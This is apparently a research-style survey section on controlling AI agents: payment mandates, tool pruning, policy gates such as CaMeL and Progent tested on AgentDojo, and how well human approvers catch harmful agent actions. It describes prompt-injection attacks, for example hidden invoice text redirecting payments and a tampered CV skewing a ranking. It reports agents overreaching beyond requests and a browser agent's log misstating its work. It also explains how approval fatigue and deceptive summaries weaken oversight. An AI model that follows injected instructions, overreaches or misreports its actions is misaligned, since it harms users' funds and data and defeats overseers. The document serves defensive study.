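The budget works only if someone outside the agent keeps the running total. AP2 requires the total to be tracked, but it relies on the agent to prevent several purchases under one open mandate. The agent must not present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule, and the specification warns that the agent is a potential attacker. The firm checking the mandate would then have to recognise it from an earlier purchase. If two firms check payments under one mandate without sharing a total, each might allow the full budget.

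Confusing cents with dollars could also defeat a limit. AP2 defines the maximum for each payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, apparently in dollars. Another example uses 20000 to mean $200. Software that read this figure as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000.

Mastercard is building similar records into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduces Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and designed to work with AP2. Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the purchase in a record that is hard to alter. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, its limits cover allowed merchants and items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments. The record can settle a dispute about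 what the user authorised, but it caps the loss only if a firm checks the limits before it pays.

### Harms that have no price

Many agents never handle money, so their limits must count something else. A company could allow each of its five agents to read 200 customer records a day. An attacker who controlled all five and went unnoticed for seven days could then read at most 7,000 records. The company could also cap how many messages an agent sends to outsiders, or allow messages only to approved addresses.

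Counts of records or messages measure harm less well than money does. Losing 5,000 pounds twice is about as bad as losing 10,000 once, but one record may contain a lunch order and the next an administrator's password. A single email can carry an entire customer database as an attachment. A cap on messages would need a cap on total data too, and neither would protect a secret that fits in one line.

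Limits can also depend on whether the company can undo an action. If deleting a file only moves it to a folder that the agent cannot empty, and staff have, say, 30 days to restore it, the company can let the agent delete files fairly freely. It can save its strictest limits for actions it cannot reverse, such as publishing a document or sending data to a stranger.

A company can also limit which tools an attacker can reach. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) presents a method for finding which tools an agent needs for each kind of task, by removing tools in a simulated environment and observing whether the agent can still finish. One task was to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. The agent ran terminal commands in 31% of its attempts, which made the terminal look necessary. Without the terminal, the agent read copies of the logs instead and succeeded about as often.

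They measure the remaining danger by what they call the blast radius. First they label some tools high-risk, such as those that change data or send it outside. Then they map which tools can pass information to which others. If H is the set of high-risk tools and R(e) is the set an attacker can reach after starting from tool e, the blast radius is

the largest value of |R(e) ∩ H| / |H| over all permitted starting tools e

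This is the share of high-risk tools that the attacker can reach from the best starting point. The table shows results averaged over 325 tasks and, for comparison, includes Progent, which enforces hand-written rules about tool use. The last column comes from a separate test on 486 prompt injections.

| Permissions | Tools available | Tasks completed | Blast radius | Injection cases with a high-risk action |
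|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% | 58.2% |
| Progent | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% | 6.1% |

PRISM reduced the blast radius by 84% and the share of completed tasks by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, Luo and colleagues used four models from 2024. Newer models would probably follow fewer of the injections, so full permissions might look less dangerous in the last column. The simulated environments were also less varied than real workplaces, where an agent might need a tool that the method had removed.

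The blast radius counts tools equally, whether they can post a comment or empty a bank account, so 15.9% of the high-risk tools could still allow most of the possible harm. Most of the injections that still led to high-risk actions were in tasks that required the agent to change something. For example, PRISM might remove the invoice agent's access to email or file deletion, but the agent needs the payment tool to do its job, so the company still has to limit how much it can pay.

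## How much useful work do the controls cost?

A policy gate that denied every payment would stop every theft, but it would also stop the company from paying its suppliers. A useful gate has to distinguish thefts from legitimate payments, and its rules sometimes block the legitimate ones. In Jing's test, the sandbox that stopped most of the remaining attacks also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Most of the larger measurements of this lost work come from a single benchmark.

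### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated settings: a bank account, a travel booking service, an office with email, a calendar and files, and a workplace that uses the messaging service Slack. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) counts 97 tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 attack cases, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's goal. Some studies use a larger set of 949 cases.

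The attacks are prompt injections. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. In the attacked version, the file contains a message, written as if by the user, with an instruction to pay another account first. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

The evaluation measures attack success rate, benign utility, and utility under attack, which is the share of tasks the agent completes when an attack is present. With 97 tasks, each task accounts for about one percentage point of benign utility. In the banking part, which has only 16 tasks, each accounts for more than six.

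### Three kinds of rule for one invoice

Suppose a manager asks the invoice agent to pay an invoice that contains hidden text from a thief. Tool filtering, like PRISM, would remove the tools this task does not need. In AgentDojo's version, a language model reads the request and chooses the tools before the agent starts. The filter cannot stop this theft because the agent needs the payment tool. It can also remove tools that the agent turns out to need. If the invoice mentions a credit note in an earlier email, an agent without access to email cannot find the credit note.

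A gate can instead check each call's arguments, the details the model fills in, such as the account and the amount. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. The company could allow payments only to the supplier's account on file and only up to the order amount.

Different tasks need different rules, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An attacker might deceive this model too, so ordinary software compares the old rules with the new ones. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

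A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of the changes did.

Rules that a model derives from a request may be too loose if the request leaves out something important. "Pay the attached invoice" does not give an account number, so the model may allow payment to any account. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports this problem with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not name the account.

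CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each value came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A reading model handles untrusted documents but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, records the source of each value and checks the rules before every tool call.

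For the invoice, the plan might be to read the amount and account number, then pay. The hidden text cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the invoice. It might still cause the reading model to return the thief's account number. But the interpreter would have a record that the number came from the invoice, and a rule that payees must come from the supplier list would block the payment. The hidden text could also inflate the amount, unless another rule checks the amount against the order.

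Knowing where a value came from does not establish whether it is genuine. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' own system, allows payments only to payees whom the user has named or the account has dealt with before. In AgentDojo's bill task, the genuine account number appears only in the bill, so NOMOS blocks the genuine payment as well as the fraudulent one. A list of approved suppliers avoids this problem for existing suppliers, but somebody would have to add each new supplier before the agent could pay that supplier's first invoice.

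### What the tests found

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) compared Progent and CaMeL with their own system of the same name. SecureClaw gives the model a short summary of a sensitive document and a reference to it, such as "INV_42". Only trusted software can turn the reference back into the document, and it carries out a request only if the request exactly matches what the policy approved. Their main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and they name no other model for this comparison.

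Kairos, a system by Hempel and colleagues, holds any action that its rules cannot determine whether to allow. The agent continues working on a provisional copy while a language model decides whether to release the action before it becomes irreversible. NOMOS converts a written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts and enforces them without a language model.

The table shows attack success and benign utility without each control and then with it. Yu and colleagues' rows cover only the banking tasks, on which they used Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. The other rows cover all 97 tasks. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Hempel and colleagues used GPT-4.1. The utility figures for Shi and colleagues' test come from Singh and Srinivasa's *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

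| Control | Tested by | Attack success | Benign utility | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% | −3.1 |
| Progent | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% to 11.5% | 82.7% to 78.2% | −4.5 |
| Progent | Ma and Schmid | 31.5% to 3.8% | 70.1% to 60.8% | −9.3 |
| Progent | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% to 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% | −16.7 |
| CaMeL | Ma and Schmid | 31.5% to 0% | 70.1% to 29.9% | −40.2 |
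| CaMeL | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% to 0.2% | 82.7% to 38.0% | −44.7 |
| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid | 31.5% to 0.6% | 70.1% to 60.8% | −9.3 |
| Kairos | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% to 2.7% | 82.7% to 85.1% | +2.4 |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% to 0% | 79.2% to 70.8% | −8.3 |
| Tool filtering | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% to 11.8% | 79.2% to 58.3% | −20.8 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in both tests, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks with it as without it. Tool filtering did worse than NOMOS on both measures, as expected, since it can only keep or remove a whole tool. Kairos's small gain in utility is probably due to chance, because Hempel and colleagues ran each test only once.

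NOMOS's 0% means that no attacker achieved their goal, but some attacks still moved money. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying someone the user had paid before, and these payments totalled $710. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such payments totalled $41,250 over 140 cases. The benchmark does not count them because the money did not reach the attacker.

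*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested rules about combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents or email outsiders, but not both in one session. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these and other checks reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points if a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points if nobody did. Both figures come from 949 cases with an attack present, so they are not directly comparable with the benign utility in the table.

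Muruaga tested security by using software to insert the attacker's tool call into the agent's work, as if the attacker controlled the model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The test therefore did not depend on the model being deceived. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task required, such as creating a calendar event, so the rules that permitted the user's action also permitted the attacker's. The other four could delete files because no rule prohibited deleting after reading.

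Controls can also recover work that attacks would otherwise disrupt, because a deceived agent often abandons the user's task. In Shi and colleagues' test, Progent raised utility under attack from 54.0% to 61.3%. If q is the share of tasks that contain an attack, the agent completes more tasks overall with Progent when

7.3q > 3.1(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 30%. Few companies face attacks that often, so the case for Progent depends on the harm it prevents rather than on the extra tasks completed.

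### Why results for the same system differ

CaMeL's original results were much better than the later ones. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in 2025, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to Yu and colleagues, this was the headline result, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. The later losses of 40 and 45 points are above that range.

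Some of the difference may come from how the later researchers set up the tests. Ma and Schmid connected CaMeL and Progent to the benchmark through adapters (software that translates between systems), which can cause failures of their own. Hempel and colleagues enforced CaMeL's security rules with nobody available to approve a blocked action. Neither study shows how much these choices mattered.

The amount of useful work lost also depends on the agent's model. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced task completion by 44.7 points with GPT-4.1 and 46.6 with Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, but only 3.3 with Llama 3.3 70B. Llama completed only 29.8% of the tasks without any defence, so its score had less room to fall. A small loss with a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a control will cause only a small loss with a strong one.

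The strictness of the controls can affect utility even more than the choice of model does. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every action that its rules could not settle, instead of letting a second model decide, benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, while attack success stayed about the same. In their tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of the rules, which helps utility but is the least secure setting. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded, but the benchmark does not count that person's time.

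The amount of useful work lost also depends on what happens after a refusal. When SecureClaw refuses an action, it suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. On 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, these suggestions raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without them.

The results can also depend on who writes the rules. Muruaga found no successful attacks when running Progent with hand-written rules, whereas 1.0% to 11.5% of attacks succeeded in the tests where a model wrote the rules. But people who know the benchmark can write rules that suit its tasks and attacks. Hempel and colleagues left outright prohibitions out of Kairos's rules because these would have reflected their own knowledge of the attacks. A company can't know in advance what attacks it will face, so results with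 hand-written rules may be too optimistic.

NOMOS's result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Its loss of 8.3 points applies only to banking, one of the four settings in which Yu and colleagues tested it.

| Setting | Tasks | Benign utility without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 20 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office | 40 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 21 | 90.5% | 14.3% |

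Weighted by the number of tasks, these results imply a fall from about 84% to 56%, or 28 percentage points. This is a fairer comparison with the tests that cover the whole benchmark.

Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. Progent lost 3.1 points in its developers' test, which is three tasks out of 97. For NOMOS in banking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw three times on the attacked Slack tasks without changing anything between runs, and utility ranged from 48.6% to 57.1%.

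### Work that nobody can plan in advance

NOMOS did so badly on Slack because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. A user might ask it to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the article's address in Bob's message, which is also where an attacker would put a malicious one. If a rule lets the agent open only addresses the user has named, it blocks both the real address and the malicious one. Paying a known supplier is much easier to control because the company knows the right account beforehand.

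AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo, has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what to do as it works. Hempel and colleagues cite the benchmark's published results for GPT-4o, which completed 53.3% of these tasks with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. They did not include CaMeL, because it fixes its plan before starting work.

With Kairos, the agent completed 51.7% of the open-ended tasks, close to the undefended rate. But when attacks were present, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. The losses came from tasks whose later steps depended on an action Kairos was holding. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when the agent had to continue past one held action, and 62% when it had to continue past two or more.

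Singh and Srinivasa found a similar conflict in small tests of a coding agent. A sandbox with no internet access prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 legitimate runs because the others required it to upload a report. When separate software made the approved uploads, the agent could finish its work, but attackers could also send secrets to the approved address. In a later test, a rule that required the exact expected text stopped both attacks but also rejected two legitimate reports with different formatting. When the rule ignored formatting, it accepted those reports and still stopped both attacks. A company can write such a rule only if it knows what the report should contain.

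### Writing the rules and running the checks

A benchmark score does not include the work of writing the rules. Muruaga needed 15 rules about prohibited combinations for the office setting, which has 32 tools, and eight for banking, which has 13. That is a manageable number, but on InjecAgent, another benchmark, removing a single rule raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Somebody also has to update the rules when the tools change. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a large organisation with hundreds of connected services could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They work for a security company and offer no measurements of this problem.

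Using a language model to write the rules saves labour, but the model makes mistakes that a gate will enforce literally. Yu and colleagues had a model convert an airline's and a retailer's written policies into rules. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones because they could not work as written. One retail policy required staff to identify each customer before taking any action. The model's rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, so the agent could not have taken any action.

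Some rules worked as written but would have prevented legitimate work. Yu and colleagues found these by replaying records of an agent working without a gate. One rule, for a telecoms company, would have refused 95.9% of the payment requests the agent made in successful runs. A company could run the same test on its own records before switching on a gate.

Good rules can increase useful work even when nobody is attacking. Yu and colleagues tested their airline rules on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation where a forbidden booking change can make the task fail. Llama 3.3 70B completed 22.8% of tasks without the gate and 46.8% with it. The same rules produced no statistically significant gain with Gemma on a single attempt at each task, and the retail rules did not significantly change task success.

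Checks in ordinary software add almost no delay. NOMOS took about three microseconds per decision, and SecureClaw's simpler policy check took about 15 milliseconds. A language model typically takes half a second to two seconds to respond. Calling another model takes more time and computation. Kairos used 17.7% more tokens, the units of text that models process, when there was no attack, and CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL's reading model could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails one after another. A customer waiting in a chat would notice that delay, though it matters little for a weekly payment run.

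### A fair comparison with refusal training

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers could train two versions of one model that differ only in their training to refuse and to resist prompt injections. They would test each version with and without the same gate, giving four combinations. The attacker would need the same number of attempts against each combination and the freedom to adapt to it. Someone who had not seen the attacks would have to write the gate's rules.

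The measure of lost work should count every legitimate task that fails, whether the model over-refused or the gate blocked it. Stricter rules and stricter training can both lower attack success while reducing utility, so researchers should compare utility at the same attack success rate. They would also need to add dishonest users and opportunities for overreach to AgentDojo, because its attacks all come from planted instructions.

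None of the studies described here ran this comparison. Shi and colleagues came closest when they added Progent to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to resist injections. Hempel and colleagues tested the original Llama 3.3 70B with and without Progent. Together, the two studies roughly cover the four combinations, which are each model with and without Progent.

| Model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
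|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

In this comparison, training reduced attack success more than Progent did (to 4.8%, compared with 8.0%), and the two together worked best. The difference between training and Progent could easily be misleading, because the studies used different test software and different models to write Progent's rules. On the ordinary Llama model, Hempel and colleagues measured attack success of 2.4% with Kairos and 0% with CaMeL, two other gates that did better than either Progent or training alone.

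A new comparison should also use current models. Without a defence, most of the agents in these tests succumbed to between 28% and 47% of AgentDojo's attacks, whereas the best models now resist nearly all the injections in Gray Swan's benchmark. Adding a gate to such a model would prevent fewer successful attacks, but any rule that blocks genuine invoices would still do so.

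## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the bad ones?

When a gate's rules cannot settle a case, a person often has to decide, so the control depends on that person's attention. Most tests of gates leave this out. Jing counted every request for approval as permission, and Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed change to the rules. Results from experiments with real reviewers vary widely. In those from 2026, the share of an agent's harmful actions that people noticed ranged from 9% to 76%.

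### What an approver needs

Suppose the gate holds a payment of 4,800 pounds until a finance employee approves or refuses it. Her screen must show what will actually happen, including which account will receive the money. She needs enough time to check the payment against evidence that the agent did not write, such as the original order and the supplier's file. She must also be free to refuse, because if every refusal means an argument with her manager, she will probably approve some payments that she doubts.

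The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, drew up a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The council adds that overseers must know what the system does badly and be able to step in before a small error spreads.

Having the authority to stop an action does not help approvers who misunderstand what it will do. The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment had the authority to stop it, but they all misunderstood the same screen.

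### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most of an agent's commands are harmless. At OpenAI, a language model that reviews requests from the company's own coding agent approved about 99% of them, so a perfect reviewer might also approve nearly everything. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual commands, which is better evidence of inattention. Plans give people more to disagree about, but users also seem to read them more carefully.

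People who get too many approval requests may start granting them without looking, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, name it a core vulnerability.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands through automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

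Experience seems to make people give agents more freedom. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. These users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well for code edits, which a programmer can reverse, but an interruption after a payment comes too late.

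*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage files, attributes 105 of 290 reported incidents partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever that script contains. The study includes only reported incidents, so it cannot show how often review fails.

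### Experiments with planted actions

To measure how many bad actions people catch, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

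Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which is also a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 the company made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It gave safety as a reason, but also wanted agents to work longer without interruption. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the code's owners would. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents stop less often. But the commands were plainly dangerous and the sample was large, so ordinary users would probably not catch most of them.

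People did better when they saw more of the relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the invoice totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so reviewers can spot the problem only if they know what went into the file.

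Four groups of 20 people saw different versions of each request.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

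Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising the same facts reduced bad approvals by a further 8 points, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. People with more information also refused more legitimate requests, so better screens don't remove the drawbacks of review.

The most detailed display showed what the action would do, including, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice data. Software outside the agent has to determine this, and in a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no useful warning about the 13 it missed.

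Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Most (88%) allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of the overreach they allowed may therefore have been help they were happy to accept.

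Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach the agent asked them about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action, although Yan did not assign all 35 to their group at random.

The share of bad requests may explain part of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Half the requests were bad in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 were bad in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers received one bad request in a whole session. Research on visual search has found a similar pattern. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a target 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. A finance employee who sees one false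 invoice among hundreds of genuine ones is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

Reviewers may also not realise when they have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible tests. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Yet in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

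Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents did not help. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when they had completed a faultless task in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single alarming incident won't keep a reviewer alert for long.

People can still add protection in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, reports that participants were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. This was partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. Stopping an agent in an experiment has few consequences for the participant, whereas an employee who stops a payment may have to explain why the supplier was not paid.

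### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. That is 29% fewer errors, but a hospital would need about 1,160 second checks to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the effect mattered in practice.

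Later reviews have not settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the second nurse checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as finding that double-checking, as nurses practise it, is not effective. This evidence does not rule out a benefit, but it gives companies little reason to assume that a second person will catch most errors.

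*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses frequently skip the second check when they are busy, or do not do it independently. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, but the second nurse worked independently for only 36 of them (1%). For most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Double-checking had no statistically significant association with errors when the rules required it. The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to double-check without being required to, perhaps because they chose cases that worried them.

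An approver who reads "invoice matches order, recommend payment" before looking at either document may be swayed by the agent's conclusion, just as a nurse may be swayed by hearing the expected dose before calculating it. To avoid this, a company could adapt the retyping check that some banks use by having the approver enter the account number from the supplier's file before seeing the agent's number.

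People may also look less carefully when they know that someone or something else has already checked. In a 2023 study, Dietlind Cymek and colleagues had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot appeared to have inspected first. The robot was usually right but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and searched almost all of it, so a record of how long an approver looked at a payment may not show how carefully they checked it.

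### Eighty minutes a day

Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls a day, the gate sends 10% of them for approval, and a proper check takes two minutes. The reviewer's daily work is

400 × 0.10 × 2 = 80 minutes

Five such agents would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one person's working day.

The 10% is an assumption, but it is close to the rate in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 720 of 10,000 actions (7.2%) in that snapshot would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, 400 calls would produce about 29 requests, which would take 58 minutes to review.

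People usually spend much less than two minutes on a request. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each of their 18 decisions, and at that speed 40 requests would take just over five minutes. A reviewer who finishes in five minutes when the company expects 80 is probably not comparing the payments with anything.

A company can reduce the load by raising the amount above which a payment needs approval. Suppose all 400 calls are payments, half of them for 100 pounds or less. The table gives illustrative figures for four thresholds.

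| Approval needed above | Requests a day | Reviewer's time | Daily value paid without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | £10,000 |
| £500 | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | £35,000 |
| £2,000 | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes | £95,000 |
| £5,000 | 12 | 24 minutes | £179,000 |

The last column also shows roughly how much a thief who controlled the agent could take each day without review. The company needs a daily limit on unreviewed payments at least that high for its ordinary payments to go through.

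Each extra hour of review reduces the exposure by less than the one before. Lowering the threshold from £5,000 to £2,000 adds 56 minutes of review a day and reduces the exposure by £84,000. Lowering it from £500 to £100 adds another three hours and 20 minutes a day and reduces the exposure by only £25,000.

A lower threshold can increase losses if the extra requests make the reviewer less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable, until she catches only 20%. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the gate sent her every request, but only 42% did when it sent her the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation doesn't show where a real company should set its threshold. But Anthropic's testers did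 get worse as requests accumulated, though they caught a much smaller share of dangerous actions to begin with.

The timing of requests also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. A company could have someone review the week's payment plan and then let the gate hold only the payments that depart from it.

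A company can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting bad requests that cannot take effect and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The results would also show whether the catch rate falls late in the day.

### When the approver is deceived too

Suppose hidden text in an invoice convinces an agent that the supplier has changed banks. The agent's summary for the approver may then read "new account details confirmed". If the approver relies on that summary, she will make the same mistake, and her review will add no protection.

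An agent's account of what it did can be false even without an attacker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. In a later study with another 12 people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. They were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

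Few people notice when an attacker has taken control of an agent they are working with. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with the help of an agent that had been manipulated. In one task, people chose a job candidate, and hidden text in one CV had manipulated the agent's ranking. When the only protection was a warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. A permanent reminder beside the agent's answers raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than other participants.

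The participants were trying to finish a task, so someone whose job is to approve payments would probably be warier. But the interrupting alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, and a real company would first need a way to detect that. Even with this advantage, three quarters of them noticed nothing.

The company can hide the agent's explanation from the approver, as in the invoice design described earlier. Anthropic does this for its automatic reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's comments, so that the agent cannot talk it into approving something.

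That protects a human approver from a false summary, but it does not tell her who owns a new account. The information in the invoice, its cover email and the agent's notes may all come from the thief. To find out, she has to ask the supplier through a channel the thief does not control, such as a phone number that was on file before the invoice arrived.

Companies had this problem long before AI agents. In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or senior colleague, often from a hacked email account, and asks an employee to send money to a new bank account. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about such fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion. The employees who made these payments were usually authorised to do so, and a second approver reading the same email would have seen the same false request.

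An employee can't verify a suspicious email by joining a call or meeting that the sender arranged. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the firm's finance chief and other colleagues, all of them AI-generated imitations, and sent about $25 million. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud.

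The agent must therefore not be able to change the phone numbers on file, or a deceived agent could replace the supplier's number with the thief's before anyone calls. A call may take ten minutes, far too long to repeat for 40 payments a day, but the company needs to call only when a supplier is new or changes its account. After that, the gate can compare every payment with the verified account, and the approver can spend her time checking whether the goods arrived and the amount is right.

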